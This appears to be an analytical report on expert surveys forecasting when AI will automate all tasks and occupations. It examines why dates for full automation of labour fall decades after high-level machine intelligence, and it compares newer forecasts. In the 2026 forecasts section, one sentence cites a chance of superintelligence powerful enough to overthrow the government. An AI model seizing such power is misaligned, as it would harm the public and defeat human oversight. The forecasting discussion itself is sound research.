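Respondents predicted that their own occupation, AI researcher, would be automated later than the other three, and even after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived. They skipped this question more often than any other in the 2023 survey, though most answered it.

The respondents' answers about single tasks suggest that they thought writing papers was much less than the whole job. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast in 2023 was an even chance that machines could replicate a good machine-learning paper within 12 years, and could carry out a study and write the paper within 19. Those dates, 2035 and 2042, are at least a decade earlier than the one forecast for the occupation of AI researcher. An AI researcher also has to choose worthwhile questions, decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power, notice when a surprising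 result is a bug and persuade colleagues to change direction.

Programming, which takes up much of a typical researcher's day, was the first of these activities to change. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote 90% of the code for many of the company's teams. That figure covers only code, not all of the teams' work. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, and most thought they could hand over no more than a fifth of their work to it completely. They tended to keep the decisions that required knowledge of the organisation or a sense of which approach was promising.

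Models also run experiments. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which saves a lot of computing power at that scale. People had chosen the problem and written the test that scored each attempt. That year the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three entirely machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the venues the survey covers. One scored high enough to be accepted. But Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger number, and workshops have much lower standards than the main conference.

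Those results are old for this field. More recently, *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies, said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the claim about what the companies believe is credible. In a personal comment on the statement, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI describes AI as already performing "superhuman feats of software engineering".

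AI companies benefit when investors think their systems are powerful, which is a reason for caution. But the signatories were asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research, which they would be unlikely to do just to advertise a product. The bigger problem is that "automating AI research" can mean less than the survey's test requires. A company might use the phrase when models do nearly all the coding, experiments and analysis while a few people still set the direction. "Could be close" also implies that the companies had not yet automated AI research.

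OpenAI has set a target date for automating something closer to the whole job. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but the 2028 target is at least 25 years earlier than the survey's date. If OpenAI met it a decade late, the survey's date would still be much too late.

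A laboratory could test whether it still needs its researchers by giving the same goal and computing budget to two groups, one of models alone and one of models working with experienced researchers. If the researchers no longer improved the results over many projects lasting several months, the occupation would have met the survey's test in practice. The projects would have to include some where nobody knows in advance what counts as success, because models do best when a computer can score their attempts. A comparison that followed the survey question more strictly would use researchers without AI tools, since the question is about the job as it was in 2022 or 2023. Models may already be close to outperforming researchers who work without those tools.

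Of the four occupations, AI researcher may well be the first to become automatable, although respondents expected it to be the last. Researchers do nearly all their work on a computer, much of it is easy to test, and the companies that build the models have a strong incentive to automate their own researchers' jobs first. High salaries add to that incentive, since a machine that costs $100 an hour to run could still be cheaper than the person it replaces.

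### Which occupation will be last?

For the question about which occupation will be among the last to become automatable, Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the categories of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The five most common were:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
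| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The answers were quite scattered, with the top category accounting for only about one in eight of the 774 people whose answers about FAOL the team analysed. The categories are also broad. Computing and mathematics includes programmers and mathematicians as well as AI researchers, science includes psychologists, and management includes politicians. Someone who wrote "psychologist" may have been thinking of empathy rather than laboratory work.

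Still, the two most popular categories are the ones closest to the respondents' own work. A serious argument for their choice is that there will be AI research to do as long as machines can't do some job, so AI researchers should be among the last people with work. But people may not be the ones doing that research. Once machines are better at AI research than people, they can work on automating the remaining jobs themselves. On this view, AI research should become automatable before the hardest occupations.

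Respondents may also have known from experience what makes research hard. They had seen how often projects fail for reasons no textbook mentions, and how much depends on choosing the right problem. But every occupation has such difficulties, and outsiders rarely see them. An AI researcher may, for example, think an electrician's job is just connecting wires.

People tend to make an exception of their own work. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 65% of Americans expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work then done by people, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in much the same form. AI researchers know far more about the technology, but they may still make the same exception.

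The questionnaire may also have led respondents to name AI researcher as the final occupation. In 2022, "AI researcher" was the last of the four occupations listed, and the question about the final occupation came next. Anyone who had just given AI researcher a very late date had an obvious answer ready. The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human also made priests and athletes less natural choices and favoured jobs that seem intellectually difficult.

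Two changes to the survey would help separate these explanations. The team could leave AI researcher off the list for a random half of respondents, which would show how much the list matters. It could also ask surgeons, electricians and teachers the same question after explaining what current systems can do. If they also named computing and mathematics, familiarity would be a poor explanation. We could learn little about machines from the 91 answers if each group named its own profession.

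Between 2022 and 2023, respondents became less confident that any job would remain unautomated for long. Among those who answered the fixed-probabilities question, the predicted date for the occupation they had named as the last to be automated moved about 32 years earlier, though the error range for that shift was 5 to 59 years.

AI has since advanced much faster in programming and mathematics than in physical work, which counts against the popular choice. Familiarity and question order probably explain more of the answers than insight does. An occupation that combines manual skill, unpredictable settings and serious consequences for mistakes, such as electrician or trauma surgeon, now looks more likely to be the last one automated.

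## Why automating all jobs is dated decades later than automating all tasks

The late date for automating the job of AI researcher is also odd because respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so machines can't reach it while people are still better AI researchers. The same mismatch puts more than half a century between the survey's dates for HLMI and full automation of labour.

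### Why jobs should not come last

An occupation is either one long, complicated task or a collection of tasks. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the same is true of every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, and respondents to both are told to ignore the advantages of being human. Full automation of labour (FAOL) therefore can't come after HLMI. It could come earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation and because FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

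FAOL must therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, because machines can do every occupation once HLMI arrives. If HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2047, FAOL has at least an even chance of arriving by then too.

The survey team noticed the problem in the first round. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), HLMI is "logically required" to come after FAOL. In the journal paper on the later rounds, Grace and colleagues write more cautiously that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to "suggest being close" to it. A job may involve more than its separate tasks, which could justify some delay, but 69 years is a long time for combining tasks that machines can already do.

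The forecasts break the rule in every round by dating FAOL later than HLMI. The table shows the gap at each probability. Portfolio's report on the 2024 round gives no 10% dates.

| Round | Delay at 10% | Delay at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 years | 77 years |
| 2022 | 21 years | 104 years |
| 2023 | 10 years | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | 56 years |

The 2023 forecast puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%, while Adamczewski's recalculation puts the chance of FAOL by that year below 20%.

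Respondents also dated some individual occupations later than HLMI, even though HLMI would cover every task in them. In 2023 they did this for both surgeons and AI researchers. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance that machines could replace AI researchers within 50 years, and an even chance of HLMI within 40. The vagueness of "all occupations" can't fully explain the gap, because these are two specific jobs and one of them is the respondents' own.

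### A contradiction between groups

No respondent gave dates for both all tasks and all jobs, so the survey doesn't show that any individual's answers were inconsistent. But respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, which makes the two groups alike on average, so comparing their answers still allows a conclusion about researchers as a whole.

If every researcher would have given FAOL at least as high a probability by 2047 as HLMI, whichever question they received, the average for FAOL would also be at least as high, apart from chance variation. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, chance would rarely change the difference between the averages by more than about four percentage points. The average for FAOL was more than 30 points lower, so some researchers must have been prepared to give FAOL a lower probability than HLMI.

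For the average probability for FAOL to be 30 points below the average for HLMI, at least 30% of researchers would have to break the rule, because one person's gap can be at most 100 points. The true share is probably much higher, since few people would answer 100% to one question and 0% to the other.

This doesn't prove that any respondent held contradictory beliefs. Someone who saw both questions might notice the conflict and change an answer. The answers also conflict only if the words mean the same thing to the respondent as they do in the argument. A researcher who takes "task" to mean a short, well-defined assignment can expect HLMI decades before FAOL without contradiction.

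Psychologists have produced similar contradictions between groups. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Most of those people would probably have accepted this logic if it had been pointed out to them.

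### Undisrupted science

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered the FAOL question could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, which would make their dates later.

The disruption would have to be very likely, though. If science avoided it until 2047, FAOL should have at least the 50% chance by then that the other group gave HLMI. FAOL's overall chance should therefore be at least half the probability that science avoids disruption. Since the forecast for FAOL was below 20%, that probability would have to be below 40%, which means respondents would have had to put the chance of a serious setback to science within 24 years above 60%.

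Nothing else in the survey suggests such pessimism. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Lesser disasters would also count, but most would delay research by a few years, as Covid did in some fields, rather than several decades. The 2016 answers would require even more pessimism. The median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, so *q* would have to be around 0.1%. That figure is rough, because medians don't combine as neatly as averages, but it is far too low for anyone to actually believe. The missing assumption probably explains very little of the gap.

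### Feasible or adopted

Some respondents may have estimated when machines would actually replace people, despite the instructions, because "full automation of labour" sounds like an economy without workers. Grace and colleagues mentioned this possibility in the preprint of the journal paper, based on their experience testing the questions. Their suggestion deserves some weight because AI Impacts tests questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means.

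The wording of the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire counts against the explanation that respondents dated the automation of all jobs later because they were thinking of adoption. The occupations questions begin with an instruction to think of feasibility, not adoption, and the request to name one of the last occupations to be automated repeats it. The HLMI question gives the instruction only once, so the respondents who gave the later dates had seen more reminders.

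The answers about particular jobs don't look like forecasts of adoption either. In 2016 the median respondent asked about fixed years gave truck driving a 75% chance of being automatable within 20 years. That would be a remarkably bold forecast if it meant that haulage companies would have replaced all their drivers by then. AI researcher is an even better test, because AI companies would be the first to use a machine that did AI research better and more cheaply, so the delay between feasibility and adoption should be short. Yet respondents gave AI researcher the latest date of the four occupations.

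Some researchers surely took slow adoption into account, and this may have added years to the average. But if it were the main explanation, researchers would have to expect employers to keep hiring people for half a century to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

### What respondents count as a task

The survey doesn't define "task". Grace and colleagues suggested in the preprint that people may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. HLMI would then mean something like a machine that can do anything a person can do at a desk, and the extra decades would be the time needed to build good robots.

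If HLMI meant only mental tasks, that could explain the date for surgeon, but not the one for AI researcher, since AI research involves almost no physical work and would still be included.

A different explanation fits the occupation of AI researcher better. People may think of a task as something narrow with clear instructions, such as translating a page, and of an occupation as including work that nobody writes down, such as choosing which problem to work on. This would explain why respondents expected machines to write a machine-learning paper so much sooner than do an AI researcher's whole job.

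Answers to another question also suggest that researchers see open-ended work as a separate obstacle. The AI Impacts summary of the 2016 round includes 74 free-form descriptions of what people misunderstand about AI. Nine of them (12%) said that people underestimate how far machines are from general ability and open-ended tasks. That share is small, but the respondents raised the idea unprompted.

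A survey can remove much of this ambiguity by specifying which tasks count. One definition of human-level machine intelligence in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey, uses the tasks in the O*NET database, which lists them by job and includes physical ones. A respondent who follows this definition can't leave out surgery or house wiring. But a list of tasks may still omit part of what makes a job difficult.

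### Examples that set the scale

Respondents who are unsure what "every task" or "all occupations" covers may rely on examples they have just seen. Most of the survey's 39 single tasks are fairly easy, and the combined forecast in 2023 gave 33 of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Someone who had just considered folding laundry and playing Angry Birds might imagine that "every task" means similarly easy work. Respondents in the FAOL group had just considered surgeons and AI researchers, so they might imagine harder work.

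The order of the questions rules out half of this explanation for at least one round. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, HLMI is in the first of seven parts and the single tasks are in the fifth, so the easy tasks can't have influenced the HLMI answers. Yet the gap that year was 104 years, the largest so far. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions, so the tasks may have come first in that round. If they did, the gap still shrank to 69 years instead of widening.

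The example occupations are a more promising explanation for the gap, because respondents are always asked about them before full automation of labour (FAOL). The table shows the median 2016 answers to both forms of the question.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
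| Occupation named as one of the last | 100 | 0% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

Respondents predicted a slightly shorter wait for FAOL than for the occupation they had named as one of the last to become automatable. This is another inconsistency, since all occupations can't be automatable before one of them is. It suggests that respondents based their date for FAOL on the one they had just given for the hardest job they could think of.

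The FAOL group had to name one of the last occupations to be automated, but the HLMI group wasn't asked to look for the hardest task. HLMI also depends on the last task that machines learn, but a respondent thinking about AI in general can easily forget this and estimate when machines will be about as capable as people. This difference explains why the FAOL date is so late. It doesn't fully explain the date for AI researcher, because respondents dated that job later than HLMI even before they had to name one of the last occupations. Perhaps listing the job with truck driver made it seem harder to automate, or perhaps simply naming it was enough.

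### How listing obstacles changes a forecast

In a 1994 paper on what they called support theory, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Naming the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underrate.

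This effect should make the predicted date for FAOL later. Death from natural causes can happen in any of several ways, and naming them made it seem more likely. But FAOL requires machines to succeed at every occupation, and failing at one is enough to prevent it. A list of occupations is therefore a list of ways FAOL could fail to happen by a given year, so it should make failure seem more likely. If the survey had listed ways to succeed, such as cheaper robots and faster chips, the same theory would predict an earlier date.

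In a 2004 study of planning, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans similarly found that people expected a task such as formatting a document to take longer if they first listed its steps.

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the list omitted several major causes, people should have assigned nearly half of the total probability to "all other problems", but they assigned it only about 14%. The HLMI question names no tasks apart from jury service, so its respondents may have overlooked obstacles in the same way.

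The size of the effect is harder to judge. AI Impacts described the 2016 difference, 10% against 0.01%, as a factor of a thousand, far more than the effect of listing natural causes of death. The difference looks less extraordinary when measured by the probability of not reaching the milestone, which was 90% for HLMI and 99.99% for FAOL. In 2023, the probability of not reaching it by 2047 was 50% for HLMI and over 80% for FAOL, a ratio of at least 1.6, compared with about 1.3 for natural deaths. The occupations questions also go further than those experiments because they ask respondents to search for the worst obstacle.

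Not every list has this effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category can make the category seem less likely, because people focus on the weak examples. Truck driver and retail salesperson are weak obstacles to FAOL, so listing only those two might have made its predicted date earlier. If listing explains the gap, most of the effect probably comes from AI researcher and the occupation that respondents name themselves.

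Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect of examples, from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. College graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events put the chance of human extinction from AI nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI Impacts points out that one example was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, that respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X", and that to its knowledge nobody else has observed the effect. AI researchers also have more mathematical training than the graduates surveyed. The study shows that examples can greatly change an estimate, but its examples illustrated small numbers rather than obstacles.

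### Noise in distant dates

The FAOL date is less reliable than the HLMI date. It has moved by at least 18 years in every survey round since the first. Fewer people also answer the FAOL question (97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022). Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the date moved about 38 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with an error range of 13 to 62 years. In 2023, researchers from the two original conferences and those from the newly added venues differed by about six years on FAOL and three months on HLMI.

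Noise makes the exact length of the gap uncertain, perhaps by a few decades, but it doesn't explain why there is a gap. If it did, FAOL should sometimes be earlier than HLMI, and it has been later in all four rounds. The gap also appears well before the distant years that depend on fitted curves. In 2023 the 10% dates were already ten years apart. People who had to name a year themselves also gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

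The best explanation is probably that respondents understand "task" too narrowly and that the questions about occupations make them look for the hardest case. Both causes fit the late date for AI researcher, which adoption and physical work don't explain. The existing answers can't show which of the two matters more, because everyone who dated occupations also saw the examples. According to Portfolio, the survey team thought after the fourth round that differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked might both contribute.

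### "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047"

People often summarise the 2023 survey in a sentence like this one. Even for HLMI, the summary should give the year by which there is an even chance of reaching it, and the newer figure for that is 2042. Whether the summary is otherwise fair depends on why the dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour differ.

| Main cause of the gap | What 2047 then means |
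|---|---|
| The assumption about science | A date that holds only if nothing seriously disrupts research |
| Thinking of adoption | A fair date for capability, while 2116 includes the time employers take |
| A narrow reading of "task" | A date for something less than human-level AI |
| Obstacles that the examples brought to mind | Too early if the obstacles are real, but closer to the truth if the examples exaggerated them |
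| Noise | The more reliable of the two dates |

A narrow reading of "task" would most undermine the sentence. A machine that could carry out any clear instruction but couldn't replace an AI researcher would fall short of what most people mean by human-level AI, so the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) would be the better one to quote.

If the examples brought obstacles to mind, the choice between the two dates is less clear. Kruger and Evans found that people made more realistic predictions after listing the steps of a task, which favours the later FAOL date. But respondents may have the wrong obstacles in mind, as recent progress in automating AI research suggests.

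Other forecasts seem to support the HLMI date over the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues list several judgement-based forecasts, including 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 2040 and 2060 from two writers on AI safety. The forecast on the site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Most of these dates are close to the HLMI date, and all are earlier than the FAOL date. However, they concern "general" or "transformative" AI, and the forecasters did not have to go through a list of jobs first. Whatever makes the HLMI date early may also affect these forecasts.

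The survey team publishes both dates. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by "1-5 decades", a range that covers both questions. Academic authors are often less careful and give only the HLMI date, as did most of the articles in Adamczewski's small sample that gave a date. The philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini cite only the HLMI result in a 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, and so do the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish in a paper on AI and interest rates. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* is one of the few pieces that discuss the discrepancy.

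AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on how the survey question was framed. Adamczewski pools the answers into a single date, 2073, which is simpler but hides the disagreement between them.

### Experiments that could explain the gap

The most direct experiment would ask the same people both questions, in random order. Their first answers would repeat the existing comparison between groups, and their second would show how they respond once they can see the conflict. If most people made the two dates agree, the gap would be largely a framing effect, and the date they changed would show which answer they trusted less. If they kept the dates decades apart, they would probably mean different things by "task" and "occupation", and the survey could ask them to explain. However, some people might change an answer only to look consistent.

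A second experiment would swap the introductions. The team could randomly include or omit the assumption about science and, independently, the questions about particular occupations, then ask about either HLMI or FAOL, for a total of eight versions.

If the list of occupations causes the gap, respondents should give HLMI a late date when it follows the list and FAOL an early date when it stands alone. If the words "task" and "occupation" cause the gap, FAOL should stay late whatever comes before it. The assumption about science should matter only if respondents expect a disaster. With about 2,500 respondents, the number who answered one of the two questions in 2023, the experiment could measure the average effect of each change on the probability for a given year to within about four percentage points. That would be precise enough, because the gap is more than 30 points.

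A variation of the survey would ask the HLMI group to name one of the last tasks machines will learn, and estimate when they will learn it, before answering about every task. If the HLMI date then moved close to the FAOL date, thinking about the hardest case would explain most of the gap, and the difference between tasks and jobs would explain much less.

Analysts may also be able to test the influence of the individual tasks without a new survey. Each respondent in 2023 received four of the 39 tasks at random. Six of the 39 had 50% dates more than ten years away, so about half of the respondents would have seen at least one of these hard tasks. If the tasks came before the HLMI question, analysts could compare the HLMI dates of respondents who saw a hard task with those of respondents who didn't. Later dates in the first group would show that examples affect what people imagine "every task"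 to include. The 2022 answers would provide a check, because the HLMI question came first that year, so the tasks should have made no difference.

Comments that respondents have already written may be the easiest evidence to obtain. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, both the HLMI question and the occupations questions end with optional boxes for comments on how people interpreted them and which considerations mattered. Readers who didn't know which question each comment belonged to could count how often people mentioned robots, regulation, unwilling employers or vague responsibilities. If the FAOL group wrote mainly about regulation and employers, the case that adoption explains the gap would be much stronger than it looks from the wording of the questions. Few people may have filled in the boxes, and those who did may not know what influenced their answers, so the comments would be better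 for finding explanations than for measuring how much each one contributes.

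## How the date changes when "every task" is replaced by another threshold

Besides "every task" and "all occupations", survey teams have asked when machines will be able to do most professions, 90% of paid tasks or all cognitive work. A lower threshold should give an earlier date, but across surveys it often doesn't, because the teams also asked different people in different years.

### Other thresholds and their dates

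For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012–13 about "most human professions". The respondents included participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as versatile as a person.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 about fixed shares of the tasks that people currently do for pay. A task counted if some AI system could do it at least as well as a typical person, so different systems could do different tasks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked their main sample about machines that collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Neither definition requires the machines to be cheaper than people.

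The forecasting group AI Futures Project runs a yearly survey with the website AI Digest. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the respondents' median date for HLMI as 2030, and defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The research group Epoch AI analysed the same answers but quotes ESPAI's definition, which it notes seems to include robotics.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) explicitly excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

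| Threshold | People asked | Asked | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | 170 responses from four groups | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (ESPAI) | 352 machine-learning authors | 2016 | 2061 |
| 50% of paid tasks, as well as a typical person | 164 attendees of AI conferences | 2018 | 2030 |
| 90% of paid tasks | The same 164 | 2018 | 2043 |
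| 99% of paid tasks | The same 164 | 2018 | 2068 |
| More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 289 machine-learning authors | 2019–20 | 2060 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (ESPAI) | 1,580 AI authors | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every task, or every cognitive task | 421 people, mostly recruited by AI Digest | Around the end of 2024 | 2030 |
| 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

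The teams also combined answers in different ways, though Zhang and colleagues found that this hardly changed their own 50% date.

### What happens when the same people see several thresholds

The 2018 survey gives the clearest evidence about thresholds, because the same people gave dates for all of them at the same time. Their combined forecasts reached a 50% probability after about 12 years for half of paid tasks, 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks took about twice as long as going from 50% to 90%.

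The size of these gaps is less certain than their order. Gruetzemacher and colleagues always presented the thresholds from lowest to highest, so respondents may have felt that each answer had to be noticeably later than the one before. The median waits were also round numbers (10, 25 and 50 years). The 99% date may be too early, because the team excluded the answers of 15 people who indicated that machines would never reach that threshold. Only five people indicated this for half of all tasks.

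A lower threshold may not bring an earlier date when different people are asked about each threshold. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed ESPAI's 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058 for "every task". Their own respondents in 2019 gave a slightly later date, 2060, for the much lower threshold of "more than 90%".

Growing pessimism between the two surveys could have hidden the effect of the lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues also put ESPAI's original question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for every task moved from 2062 to 2076. If the whole field had become 14 years more pessimistic, the 2019 date for "every task" would have been about 2072, and the lower threshold would have made the date 12 years earlier. But with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant, so the field may not have become more pessimistic.

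Another possibility is that people can't judge what "90%" means without something to compare it with. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for an intact copy with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but those who saw both preferred the larger one. Similarly, "more than 90% of tasks" and "every task" may both sound like "nearly everything" to someone who sees only one of them.

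This would make it risky to adjust a survey date to a different threshold. For example, subtracting 26 years from an ESPAI date to estimate when machines will do 90% of tasks assumes that ESPAI's respondents were thinking about the last few tasks.

### Why the last 1% can take decades

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 paid tasks, 700 are desk work and 300 are physical. Machines can do none of them at first. Every two years they learn to do half of the remaining desk tasks, and every six years they learn to do half of the remaining physical ones. The table shows how long they take to reach each threshold, counting the list as finished when one task or fewer remains.

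| | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk and physical work | 11 years | 29 years | 49 years |
| Desk work only | 7 years | 13 years | 19 years |

After 29 years, machines can do all the desk tasks, and the ten tasks left are physical. Reducing those ten to one takes a little over three more halvings, or 20 years. Over that time, the share of tasks that machines can do rises by less than one percentage point, so most people might notice little change, but the "every task" threshold is still not met.

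Leaving out physical work shortens the forecast for every task from 49 years to 19, even though the machines' assumed abilities are the same. The gap between 99% of tasks and all tasks also shrinks, from 20 years to six. Someone who expects AI to do all cognitive work by 2030 and someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s could therefore disagree only about progress in robotics.

The date for "every task" also depends on how finely one divides the work. If the list split each physical task into ten equally difficult ones, automating everything on it would take another 20 years. This is a good reason to prefer thresholds such as 99%, which are much less sensitive to the length of the list. But a percentage requires a rule for weighting tasks. The survey could count a rare repair and a job that millions of people do every day as one task each, or it could weight them by hours worked.

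The steady halving is the most doubtful assumption. The last ten tasks might all need the same thing, such as a robot hand as good as a human one. A single invention could then complete the list, so that "99%" and "all" were reached at almost the same time. The 2018 respondents didn't seem to expect such a jump from general-purpose AI. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about one broadly capable system instead of a collection of specialised ones, the forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks were still 23 years apart.

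### How much depends on who answers

ESPAI's fourth round and the AI Digest survey both took place around the end of 2024. Their dates for HLMI were 2042 and 2030. If Epoch AI quotes the definition correctly, the threshold was the same, so most of the 12-year difference must come from who answered. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Readers who choose to follow AI progress that closely probably expect more of it than the average conference author. If respondents were thinking only of cognitive work, as the AI Futures Project describes it, the lower threshold also explains some of the difference.

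Toby Walsh's 2017 survey also shows how much the predicted date depends on who is asked. Readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave a median date of 2039 for HLMI, more than 20 years earlier than the medians for his expert groups.

The early date from 2012–13 also depends partly on who was sampled. The overall median was 2040 because 72 of the 170 responses came from people at the AGI conferences, whose median was 2040. The 29 highly cited AI researchers who answered gave a median of 2050, as did the members of a Greek AI association. The highly cited researchers are the group most like ESPAI's respondents, and their date is only 11 years earlier than ESPAI's from 2016. The lower threshold, "most human professions", may explain the difference, though the surveys were also more than three years apart.

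### Forecasts from 2026

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Their median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, is conditional on most LEAP panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute first asked the experts how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%.

Comparing this with ESPAI's dates requires including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. The chance by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, at about 2057. This rough date is 15 years later than the one from ESPAI's newest round, even though LEAP leaves out physical work and its panel answered more than a year later. LEAP's threshold is higher in one respect, since the system must match the best tenth of professionals,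 but the difference in dates probably has more to do with who is on the panel.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by 13 prominent researchers and executives, Metaculus, and FutureSearch itself. Its threshold is that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it says some of the forecasters used rather different definitions. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect. These forecasters seem to have reacted to the latest models.

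The AI Futures Project's staff expect much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts a narrower milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

One of their methods for dating that milestone can be done by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of spring 2028. The starting value is very uncertain, since Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up while one study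 measured between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only a year, as long as the doubling continues. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without any government slowing it.

In November 2026, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, several people gave still earlier dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nothing slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's forecast that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates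 AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that people who compare such dates often mean different milestones.

In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. In 2025 he had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could do "literally everything" a remote worker does by about 2045. His forecast has moved at least five years earlier in under two years, and more if "full automation" also includes physical work.

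Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his main disagreement with Erdil is whether AI that improves AI research will set off a rapid chain of further improvements without much more computing power. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree about how progress will happen, so a shared definition wouldn't remove the difference.

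### When a share of panellists became a probability

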